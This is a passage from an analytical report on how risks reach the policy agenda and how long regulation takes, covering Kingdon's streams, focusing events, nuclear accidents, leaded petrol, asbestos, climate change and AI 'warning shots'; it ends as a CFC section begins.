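Scholars have used Kingdon's ideas far more than they have tested them. Michael Jones and colleagues (2016; not Bryan Jones's group) examined 1,933 works since 2000 that cited the framework and found that only 311 applied it. Those 311 covered 65 countries. According to Cairney and Jones, 88 per cent were qualitative, 34 per cent discussed all five of Kingdon's main concepts, and just 39 of the 311 stated clear hypotheses. In an update, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 more applications between 2014 and 2022. Health, governance and the environment accounted for 65 per cent of them. Technology had its own category but was not among the six most common, so the evidence comes mostly from fields with established agencies and specialists.

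Cairney and Jones blame the framework's low "barrier to entry": a researcher can read a chapter or two of Kingdon and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis. They looked closely at 41 articles from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, a leading advocate of the framework, had chosen to illustrate its use. Only three tested hypotheses, and five had revised the concepts so heavily that they were hard to compare with Kingdon's. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) attributes both the framework's popularity and its weakness to a metaphor flexible enough to fit almost anything.

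That flexibility makes it easy to argue in a circle. After a law passes, a researcher can find something that happened shortly beforehand, call it a policy window, and appear to confirm the framework. To avoid this, researchers must be able to recognise a window without knowing whether anyone used it. The rule that a problem window opens when a condition threatens the government's re-election is an improvement, because researchers can look for the threat in polls taken before the decision.

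Supporters have also stated a central hypothesis that could turn out to be false. In Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's version, agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. This improves on a metaphor, but "more likely" is a weak claim, because it could still be true even if there were many cases where all the conditions held and nothing happened.

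Researchers also disagree about whether the streams are independent. Robinson and Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found the same people taking part in both the problem and policy streams. Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a "conceptual device", so the streams need only flow as if they were independent. That is a reasonable way to organise a case study, but it means evidence cannot count against the assumption. The overlap could matter in practice with a new technology, because the few people who understand the danger may be the only ones able to design a remedy. They could then prepare a solution while still arguing that there is a problem.

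Zohlnhöfer and Herweg accept much of the older criticism but argue that it no longer describes the best work. They point to shared definitions, advice on measuring the concepts, and quantitative tests of single parts of the framework, such as DeLeo and Duarte's study of how indicators affect agendas. Researchers who still use the framework carelessly, they write, "cannot claim that they cannot do better". Cairney doubts that the improvements will spread. In an abstract listed in the contents of a journal's anniversary issue on Kingdon (Sciences Po Lyon, *Contenu du sommaire*, 2024), he argues that greater rigour will appeal to a small core of specialists but not to the many scholars who have only bought Kingdon's book.

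Autocracies are a harder test, because Kingdon built his account on a country with competitive elections and a free press. In 16 hypotheses about autocracies, Herweg and colleagues expect these governments to ignore problems for longer, except where a problem threatens the regime or touches its ideology. They also expect the leader's approval to outweigh cost and feasibility. Interest groups can still obstruct policy, and Herweg and colleagues cite research by Wu on China, where the property industry and local governments twice blocked a reform of urban demolition policy. By 2024, Annemieke van den Dool and Caroline Schlaufer had assembled 101 English-language articles that apply the framework to autocracies, according to the Sciences Po Lyon listing, but they want researchers to move beyond case studies. For a fast-moving technology, the hypotheses imply that an autocracy might act very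 quickly if its leaders feel threatened and slowly otherwise. Leaders who control the press can also keep a warning from reaching the public.

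## Which events push a risk onto the agenda?

Kingdon counted focusing events among the things that can open a policy window, but he defined them loosely, including disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' own bad experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that researchers could list such events and check what followed them. His work and later studies suggest that a disaster often draws some official attention to a risk, but that whether a new rule follows depends heavily on who was already working on the problem.

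### Birkland's definition

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. The event does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

A sudden event leaves the responsible firm or agency no time to prepare its account. In the invented roof-coating case, a count of poisoned ponds that rose slowly over ten years would be an indicator, and officials could argue over every increase, whereas a single storm that put forty schoolchildren in hospital would be a focusing event. Officials handle common harms by routine, so a rare event such as a plane crash gets an inquiry while a month of road deaths does not. When the harm is concentrated, the victims can find one another and reporters know where to go.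 If everyone hears the news at once, the specialists who control a field lose the advantage of hearing it first.

Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. A chemical spill at Basel in 1986 killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but got relatively little coverage. Other theories include more kinds of events. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, note that researchers on punctuated equilibrium have counted court rulings as shocks, and that another school counts recessions. Birkland's definition excludes both, but it allows a researcher to list every large oil spill before looking for the consequences, which avoids some of the circular reasoning that troubled Kingdon's followers.

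### Who is ready to use the attention

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in American politics. All four could draw attention in Congress, but they differed in who was in a position to use that attention.

Seismologists and engineers formed an organised group that had worked for years on ways to reduce earthquake damage. After an earthquake, they came to hearings to argue for research and stronger buildings. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977, six years after a destructive earthquake in San Fernando, California. Hurricanes had no comparable group. The witnesses at hurricane hearings were mostly officials, who talked about relief money, so the hearings did less to reduce the damage from the next storm. The earthquake group and the 1977 programme probably strengthened each other, since the programme paid for research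 that kept the specialists together.

The House and Senate had been deadlocked over a national oil spill liability law since 1975, so a proposal already existed when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The House passed a bill that November by 375 votes to 5, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990. This is close to what Kingdon's account would predict, with fourteen years of softening up before the policy window opened.

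Nuclear power already had organised supporters and opponents when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn counted 52 mentions of the accident in hearings of the Congress then sitting and three in those of the 1987–88 Congress. In the meantime, the House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. DeLeo and colleagues describe something similar after school shootings, when rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem, partly to crowd each other out. Advocates who are ready for a disaster therefore help most when their opponents are weak or divided.

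### Do disasters change votes?

Kahn tested whether disasters change how individual members of Congress vote. He took 380 House votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, had picked as important. Fifteen of them came soon after one of five disasters: Three Mile Island, the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. He then compared each representative's votes on those fifteen with the same person's votes on other environmental matters in the same year. In simplified form,

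chance of a pro-environment vote = representative's usual tendency + effect of the year + *B* × *D*,

where *D* is 1 if the vote followed one of the disasters and 0 otherwise. If disasters win people over, *B* should be positive. Kahn's estimate was −5.4 percentage points. Representatives were also 2.1 points more likely to miss a disaster-related vote, compared with an average absence rate of 9.8 per cent. Some may have preferred not to go on record while voters were watching.

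Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists in Congress asked for more after a disaster. In *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a news release about the study, he says the result is often "legislation that goes too far". Sponsors of the disaster bills had voted pro-environment about 73 per cent of the time over their careers, compared with 57 per cent for sponsors of other bills. In the votes up to 1998, for which Kahn had the sponsors' names, *B* was −3.3 points. It shrank to −0.7, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once he took the sponsor's voting record into account.

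Responses also varied widely around the average, both by disaster and by campaign funding. Representatives were 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills and 27 points less likely on Chernobyl bills. Those who took no corporate campaign money became 5.7 points more favourable after a disaster, and that figure fell by 7.5 points for each additional tenth of a representative's campaign funds that came from corporations.

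Kahn had well over 100,000 individual votes but only fifteen disaster bills, so a few unusual ones could change the result. The League also leaves out most near-unanimous votes. The fifteen include four votes on amendments to the oil-spill bill, but not the 375–5 vote on the bill itself. More importantly, *B* compares votes that took place, and a disaster's main effect may be to bring about a vote. A year after Bhopal, the House voted 212–211 to make companies publish their emissions of dangerous chemicals. Kahn's method can compare that vote with others from the same year, but it cannot show whether the proposal would have reached the floor without the disaster. His result is good evidence against the idea that disasters convert legislators, but it provides little evidence about whether they change the agenda.

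Studies of natural disasters find more change. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2018) looked at federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 and found that members of Congress whose districts had a hurricane supported more environmental regulation the following year. Most of the change came from members with safe seats or strong environmental records, and they lost votes at the next election as a result. Elliott, Nguyen-Tien and colleagues (2023), in *Climate-related natural disasters and voting behavior*, compared 44 years of Senate votes with disaster losses in each state. A summary of that work, *The Politics of Natural Disasters* (2020), reports that senators responded to unusual numbers of deaths but not to unusual economic losses, and that the response came late and soon faded.

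Disasters can also help special interests. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, members of Congress vote more in line with their special-interest donors for about three days after a catastrophe, while television news is focused on the disaster.

### Three nuclear accidents

Treaties are harder to obtain than laws, because governments have to agree with one another. Three nuclear accidents had very different results.

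At Three Mile Island, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor core, but very little radiation escaped. Public support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 per cent the month before the accident to 46 per cent the month after. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning and expanded a scheme that puts at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The industry founded its own inspection body, but no treaty followed.

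The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May, the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Member states adopted both that September, five months after the explosion. The first, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, took effect on 27 October 1986 and requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send a significant radioactive release across a border. The second, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the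 Case of a Nuclear Accident*, covers emergency help.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The accident got the highest severity rating, the same as Chernobyl, but IAEA members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding treaty amendment that would have required safety upgrades at older plants, but in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration.

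Five conditions might explain the difference.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | Almost none | Severe | Slight |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Solution available | Mainly domestic | Detailed guidelines on notification and assistance | Some treaties already in force; new proposal costly |
| Governments' interests aligned | Little pressure to act jointly | Yes, on notification | No, on upgrades |
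| International result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Non-binding plan |

All three accidents had a clear cause and an existing institution, so these two factors cannot explain why the results differed. They may still be necessary. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so Cold War opponents had a place to meet. But an institution is not sufficient. The World Health Organization (WHO) existed when COVID-19 appeared, and the harm crossed every border, yet its members did not decide to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021 and adopted it in 2025, without the United States. The origin of the virus was also in dispute, which gave governments a source of conflict they had not had after Chernobyl.

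Harm across borders fits the pattern for treaties. It seems to matter less for domestic rules, since Bhopal changed American law from another continent.

The evidence that solutions were already available is unusually good. In February 1982, the IAEA's governors asked for a study of emergency assistance, which led to the agency's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). A second set of guidelines dealt with telling neighbouring countries about a release. In a bulletin article after Chernobyl, the IAEA (1986) explains that the governors asked the drafters to take both sets into account. It also traces the idea to a Nordic agreement of 1963 and to model agreements that the agency sent to its members in 1967, so the five months followed more than twenty years of preparation.

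The conventions also cost governments little, since a duty to warn neighbours costs almost nothing until there is an accident, whereas the Swiss amendment could have meant expensive work on dozens of old reactors. Chernobyl did not quickly produce binding rules on running reactors safely, and a general treaty on nuclear safety came only in 1994. Three accidents are too few to separate the effects of fallout, preparation and cost, but the record gives no reason to expect that a disaster will quickly produce a treaty that is both new and demanding.

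### Crises without a single moment

Birkland's definition fits an explosion or a shipwreck much better than a harm that builds up over months. DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against each part of it. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but it was not confined to one place or community. It was also not sudden for American policymakers, because China reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019 and the virus was not spreading within US communities until late February. They also argue that officials knew before the public did. This argument is weaker than the others because the New York Times first reported on the outbreak on 6 January, a day before the US Centers for Disease Control activated its emergency management structure, though coverage became widespread only in February and March.

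COVID-19 still took over the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted entries about new diseases in the Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in Congress, for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They report that an increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70 per cent more such entries. But their model uses a logarithmic scale, so its coefficient of 0.706 implies roughly a doubling (e<sup>0.706</sup> ≈ 2.03). Only three of the 103 quarters fall within the pandemic, so the size of the effect is uncertain either way.

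They conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. A statistic that worsens fast enough can draw a legislature's attention much as an explosion does. They sort crises by how quickly cases accumulate and how long the effects last.

| | Effects last weeks | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases build up slowly** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention in Washington | Avian influenza: time to prepare before the worst |
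| **Cases build up rapidly** | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters: intense attention that soon fades | COVID-19: several policy windows within one crisis |

Congress had several windows for action but used them mainly for emergency response rather than prevention. The eleven COVID-19 laws it passed between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief act, all dealt with the immediate emergency. DeLeo and colleagues expected wider reform once the pandemic receded. In December 2022 Congress made some changes, such as requiring the Senate to confirm the director of the Centers for Disease Control, but these were modest compared with the relief spending.

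A crisis can move from one cell of the table to another. This shift is hard to plan for when a technology spreads by doubling, because its harm looks slow at first. Officials may think they have years to prepare and then have to pay for relief.

### The disasters that changed nothing

Much of what people believe about focusing events comes from disasters that led to famous laws. A historian who starts from the Oil Pollution Act will find the Exxon Valdez spill behind it, but working back from laws misses the spills that led to none. If one disaster in ten produces a reform, case studies drawn from the reforms will make it look as if every disaster does. Kahn's five disasters have a related problem, because he chose them for their fame.

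In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 10,976 natural hazard events with policy in 85 countries. Under an international agreement on reducing disaster risk, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011, by their own historical standards, did not improve their scores more than other countries by 2011–2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but the relationship with disasters was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered far more disaster deaths than usual, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 points and Japan's barely changed.

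The study relies on governments' ratings of themselves, which may be lenient, and a bad disaster might lead a government to lower its own rating. The study also averages over four-year periods, so it could miss a single shock that changed one law. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that disasters generally lead to better preparation. Disasters seem to do so in some places, but researchers cannot identify the conditions from case studies of successes alone.

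### Can a demonstration replace a disaster?

A capability demonstration is an event that shows what a technology can do but causes little harm itself. It can technically meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which includes events that only reveal possible harm. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also alarmed governments before most of the expected harm had occurred, although it revealed damage already under way rather than a new capability.

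The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 hurt nobody, but within a year the US Congress had created NASA and voted money for science education. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Eleven months later, a European protocol banning human cloning opened for signature. The House of Representatives voted for a US ban in 2001, but the Senate never passed one.

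Demonstrations can produce fast legislation, though not always the kind worried scientists would want. Sputnik led the United States to speed up its own rocketry. A disaster has victims and is hard to present as good news, whereas a demonstration is open to competing interpretations. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 looked to some like a warning and to others like a business opportunity. Dolly had a clearer meaning because many people already objected to human cloning and no large industry depended on it. The finding that senators respond to deaths but not to economic losses also suggests that a demonstration will usually have less force than a disaster, although that evidence concerns the weather.

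### Relying on warning shots

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an incident serious enough to convince governments of a much greater danger but not itself a global catastrophe. Some people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to do little until one happens. They reason that the danger is abstract, that politicians have more immediate problems, and that Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill led to action within months after years of argument had failed. A warning shot is also evidence of which fears were justified, so it eases the problem Collingridge described, that people must regulate a technology before they understand it.

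Others reply that governments can make rules before a disaster happens, as they did with the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Some add that an AI catastrophe, unlike most industrial accidents, would threaten politicians themselves, so they should treat it more like the prospect of war, though this depends on their believing the forecast. Sceptics answer that it usually takes a visceral experience, rather than an abstract prediction, to change people's minds. Vivid scenarios and films might provide some of that experience, but there is little evidence of how much they can influence legislation.

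Timing is a more serious difficulty with waiting. Suppose that suitable warning shots occur at random, on average *λ* times a year, that the risk window lasts *L* years, and that a rule takes *d* years to make and bring into force. The chance that at least one comes early enough is

1 − e<sup>−*λ*(*L* − *d*)</sup>.

If warning shots come once a decade on average and rule-making takes two years, there is a 94 per cent chance that one comes early enough for rules to be finished within a thirty-year risk window, and a 26 per cent chance for a five-year window. This assumes that every warning shot leads to rule-making, which the studies of disasters give no reason to believe.

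A fast-spreading technology may have more accidents because more people are using it, but most would come late. If use and accidents both double every year for five years, fewer than a quarter of the accidents happen in the first three years, when a rule that takes two years to make could still arrive in time. The first serious accident might also be the main harm, and so come too late to serve as a warning. An AI failure could be harder to trace than fallout from a reactor, because a company can blame the user and the user can blame the model.

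Anyone who expects a warning shot has a reason to start drafting now. The experts who met after Chernobyl had the IAEA's guidelines to work from, and they would have had much less if the reactor had exploded five years earlier.

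## How long do slow-onset risks wait for regulation?

Leaded petrol, asbestos and climate change did most of their harm over decades, and governments took decades to pass rules that reduced it, but the delays came at different stages. American officials took up the dangers of leaded petrol within about two years of the first warning, then dropped the issue for forty years, while officials mostly ignored asbestos and climate change for a generation before acting on them.

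### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", a fault in how fuel burned that kept engines inefficient. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked whether General Motors had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

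In late October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York banned the sale of leaded petrol. The deaths came close to meeting Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event because they were sudden, rare and confined to a few workforces.

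The Surgeon General called a national conference for 20 May 1925. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the Secretary of the Interior told delegates he assumed they would deliberate for some days, but they finished in less than seven hours. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said nobody had shown any danger to the public. Several medical professors answered that the companies should have to prove the product safe. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that an inspector can control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. The delegates barely discussed alternatives, although about two dozen other industrial nations were already blending alcohol into petrol to stop knock, and Midgley himself had promoted the practice in 1921.

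Leaded petrol was on the federal government's agenda, but no federal body had the authority to restrict it. The Surgeon General opened the conference by explaining that no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over the shipment of such substances, even if they proved harmful. Restrictions were a matter for states and cities. The service had also lacked the money to test the additive on animals, so the Bureau of Mines had done so, with funding from General Motors and an agreement that the manufacturer could review drafts.

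The manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if it was properly regulated, but warned that longer exposure might reveal slow poisoning and urged the government to keep investigating, which the government did not do. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* offered the states model rules, and in 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon. Ethyl agreed to the limit, which removed the pressure for a binding one.

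The deaths probably focused attention on the wrong harm. They showed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill factory workers quickly, a danger that better ventilation and handling could largely prevent. The danger to the public came from small doses over many years, which caused no sudden deaths for newspapers to report. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech of April 1925 in which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that almost every driver would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

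By the mid-1930s, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. The industry paid for almost all the research on the lead's effects, most of it by the toxicologist Robert Kehoe. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. Critics objected that everyone at the plant was exposed. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but their food and utensils also contained lead. Federal officials returned to the question in January 1959 to consider raising the limit to 4 cubic centimetres. The US Public Health Service committee prepared partly by reading the bulletins of 1925 and 1926.

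Clair Patterson, a geochemist and an outsider to the subject, broke Kehoe's hold on it. He had found lead contaminating his samples while working out the age of the Earth. He then measured lead in old ice and other uncontaminated material, and in 1965 argued that the levels Kehoe called normal were far above natural ones. The following year Senator Edmund Muskie questioned both men at hearings on air pollution, about four decades after the issue had left the agenda.

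### Why the United States acted in the 1970s

A binding federal rule took another seven years. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect people from environmental hazards. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the government created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The industry had also split. General Motors had sold Ethyl in 1962 and now planned to meet limits on other pollutants with catalytic converters, and lead ruins these converters.

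In January 1973 EPA ordered fuel companies to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974, to protect catalytic converters. Limiting lead in all petrol for health reasons was harder. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted that rule in their first jobs after training, faced opposition from public health scientists as well as industry. During the 1973 oil embargo, senior officials told them that removing lead was politically impossible. Then an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, obtained a court order that gave EPA 30 days to decide. EPA (1973) announced the limits on 28 November, with a schedule that cut the average lead content from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.6 in 1978. It estimated that the change would raise crude oil use by 0.4 per cent.

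The manufacturers sued. EPA suspended enforcement in February 1975 and lifted the suspension in 1976, the year it won on appeal, according to a chronology in its *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996). EPA (1985) later cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10. Leaded fuel made up only 0.6 per cent of sales by the time Congress's ban on its road use took effect on 1 January 1996 (EPA, 1996). The average American child's blood lead had fallen from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991.

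In Europe's decision on unleaded petrol, Kingdon's streams met largely by luck. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, ruled out lead-free petrol in 1981. In April 1983 a royal commission recommended it, and the government agreed within half an hour. A well-funded campaign had made lead a public issue, and an election was near. Britain still needed other European governments to agree. Germany, alarmed about dying forests, wanted catalytic converters to reduce the pollution, and these required unleaded petrol. Nigel Haigh, who wrote this account for Needleman and Gee's chapter, calls it "pure chance" that the two concerns coincided. A European directive followed in 1985.

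Other countries took much longer. The British manufacturer Octel bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. In 2021 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that Algeria had become the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Asbestos and climate change

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and a medical inspector saw sharp, glass-like particles under a microscope. The Home Office commissioned a full study only in 1928, after doctors had described fatal scarring of the lungs in asbestos workers. For the study, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price examined 363 workers and found scarring in about a quarter of them, and in roughly four-fifths of those with twenty or more years of exposure. The government issued the Asbestos Industry Regulations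 in 1931, and they took effect in March 1932.

Those regulations covered dust in certain manufacturing processes. They did not protect most of the builders, shipyard workers and insulation workers who handled asbestos after it left the factory, and Britain extended its controls to them only at the end of the 1960s. Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears thirty years or more after exposure, so each generation of workers could look healthy while asbestos was still going into new buildings. Manufacturers helped to obscure the danger by having the word "cancer" replaced with less familiar terms in early studies of workers, according to Needleman and Gee. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the mid-1980s and white asbestos in 1999. Two decades later, mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year there. In the United States, EPA banned most asbestos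 products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later.

Climate change has an even longer chain between cause and harm. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, but he expected the warming to be welcome, so his work is hard to count as a warning. A 1965 report by President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers is easier to count as one. They expected carbon dioxide to rise by about a quarter by 2000 and thought this might noticeably change the climate. Governments began serious work in 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate during a hot summer and the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

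The 1992 climate convention is a binding treaty but sets no binding numerical limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such limits for industrialised countries. It took effect in February 2005 and applied to emissions from 2008 onwards, without the United States, which never ratified it. Fossil-fuel companies and their allies spent years disputing the science, as the lead industry had done. Their position was stronger than the lead industry's, because refiners could replace lead for a fraction of a cent per gallon, while in 1988 nobody had a cheap replacement for coal and oil. Public concern in the United States rose in the late 1980s and again in the 2000s, then fell after the financial crisis of 2008. By 2024, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level.

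### Measuring the delay

Few people have tried to measure how long regulation takes across different technologies. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from June 2013 posted on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, defines "regulatory delay" as the time between a technology becoming feasible and the government permitting it, and "regulatory lag" as the time between feasibility and the first rules made in response. The notes estimate lags of more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about thirty for computer hacking. They infer that AI could advance for five years or more without any meaningful political control.

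The estimates depend heavily on where the count starts and stops. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998 and grew rapidly from 2005. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules on trading halts within five weeks. The notes treat those rules as too minor to end the lag, which is a reasonable judgement but still a judgement. The hacking lag, counted from telephone fraud in the mid-1960s, is only about twenty years if it ends with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and nearer to thirty if it ends when serious prosecutions began around 1990. The self-driving figure ends with a Nevada law of 2011 that Google had requested so that the state could test and certify its cars. By the notes' definitions, that is closer to a delay than a lag. Three hand-picked cases with such flexible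 dates can show that a lag of several years is possible, but not how common it is.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which includes the chapter on leaded petrol, has much richer histories. Like its 2001 predecessor, it examines whether governments could have acted sooner on known hazards. This approach is useful for studying mistakes, but it gives a poor estimate of the average delay because hazards that regulators dealt with promptly are less likely to become case studies, and warnings that proved false don't belong in a history of hazards. In a separate study of false alarms in the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged examples and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. That is a good reason to take early warnings seriously, although the count leaves out warnings that everyone forgot.

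Estimates of the lag vary widely even for a single well-documented technology. Needleman and Gee put the lag for leaded petrol at 50 to 70 years, and Bill Kovarik writes in *Ethyl lead gas history* that 50 years passed before any challenge had an influence. The table shows the number of years between various start and end points.

| Start of the count | First federal limit for health, 1973 | US road ban in force, 1996 | Last country stops, 2021 |
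|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's warning, 1922 | 51 | 74 | 99 |
| Patterson's paper, 1965 | 8 | 31 | 56 |
| A federal agency gains clear authority, 1970 | 3 | 26 | 51 |

Counting New York's 1924 sales ban as the endpoint would shorten the wait from Clark's warning to two years. Depending on the endpoint, one can truthfully report a wait of two years or 99, and so make government look quick or hopeless. The bottom row is perhaps the most informative, because it shows that once an agency had the authority, it produced a rule in three years, despite an oil crisis and a determined industry. Most of the delay came before any such agency existed.

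### Does law really trail technology?

All these measures, like the pacing problem, are based on the idea that technology arrives first and law catches up. The University of Oxford calls this account widely accepted in its description of a 2025–26 lecture series. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, has long argued against it. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, she says that law shapes what people accept as proof, who can own an invention and how much risk is tolerable, and so affects which discoveries people make. Kritikos (2018) likewise writes in *What if law shaped technologies?* that technology "does not operate outside its legal context". A statement from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gives patents, export controls and technical standards as examples of rules that both regulate a technology and distribute power over it.

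The history of leaded petrol suggests that commercial interests and legal standards of proof, as well as new science, affected when the government acted. General Motors could profit from patents on its lead additive but could not patent ordinary alcohol, which gave it a reason to prefer lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl's leaded petrol, which it declared "entirely safe to the health of" motorists. In 1925 doctors had, in practice, to show that the fuel was dangerous. By 1973 scientists still disagreed about the effects of low doses, but EPA read the Clean Air Act as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence. In 1976 an appeals court agreed that regulation should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

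But none of this removes the lag. In 1950 the United States had plenty of law about petrol, but no federal law limited the lead in it, and children breathed the exhaust. Jasanoff shows that "no regulation" never means "no law", and that governments can influence a technology early through patents, purchasing or rules of evidence, but not that they used that influence to protect anyone. Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, frames the problem more practically. She wants a legal system that keeps treating technologies fairly and effectively as they change, and she doubts that careful drafting, such as "technology-neutral" statutes, can achieve this alone. On this view, late rules are one problem among several, including old rules that no longer fit.

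### The five dates

For the five dates, a "binding rule" is one that restricts the hazard itself and applies nationally or, for climate change, internationally. This definition excludes New York's ban and the voluntary limit of 1926.

| | Leaded petrol (US) | Asbestos (Britain) | Climate change (international) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922, to officials; in public by 1925 | 1898 | 1965 |
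| Entry on the government agenda | 1924; again in 1966 | 1928 | 1988 |
| First binding rule | 1973 | 1931 | 1997 |
| Rule in force | 1976 | 1932 | 2005 |
| Entrenchment | Mid-1930s | About the 1950s | Before 1965 |

The time from warning to a rule in force was 54 years for leaded petrol, 40 for climate change and 34 for asbestos. Asbestos took 30 years to reach the agenda and three more to get a rule. Leaded petrol reached the agenda in two years but took another 49 to get a rule, so earlier attention did not bring earlier regulation. The asbestos rule took effect before the material was entrenched in British building, but it did not cover most of the people who later died from exposure.

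The dates for entrenchment are the roughest, but they show that a slow-onset risk can have a fairly short risk window. The harm from leaded petrol built up over decades, yet most American petrol contained lead only about fourteen years after Clark's warning.

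## Why were CFCs restricted in two steps, in 1978 and 1987?

CFCs also do their damage over decades, but regulators twice acted on them quickly. American agencies banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after the first warning and before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs for all uses, thirty months after signing a convention that contained no limits. The dates only partly support the usual explanation for the second step, which is the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

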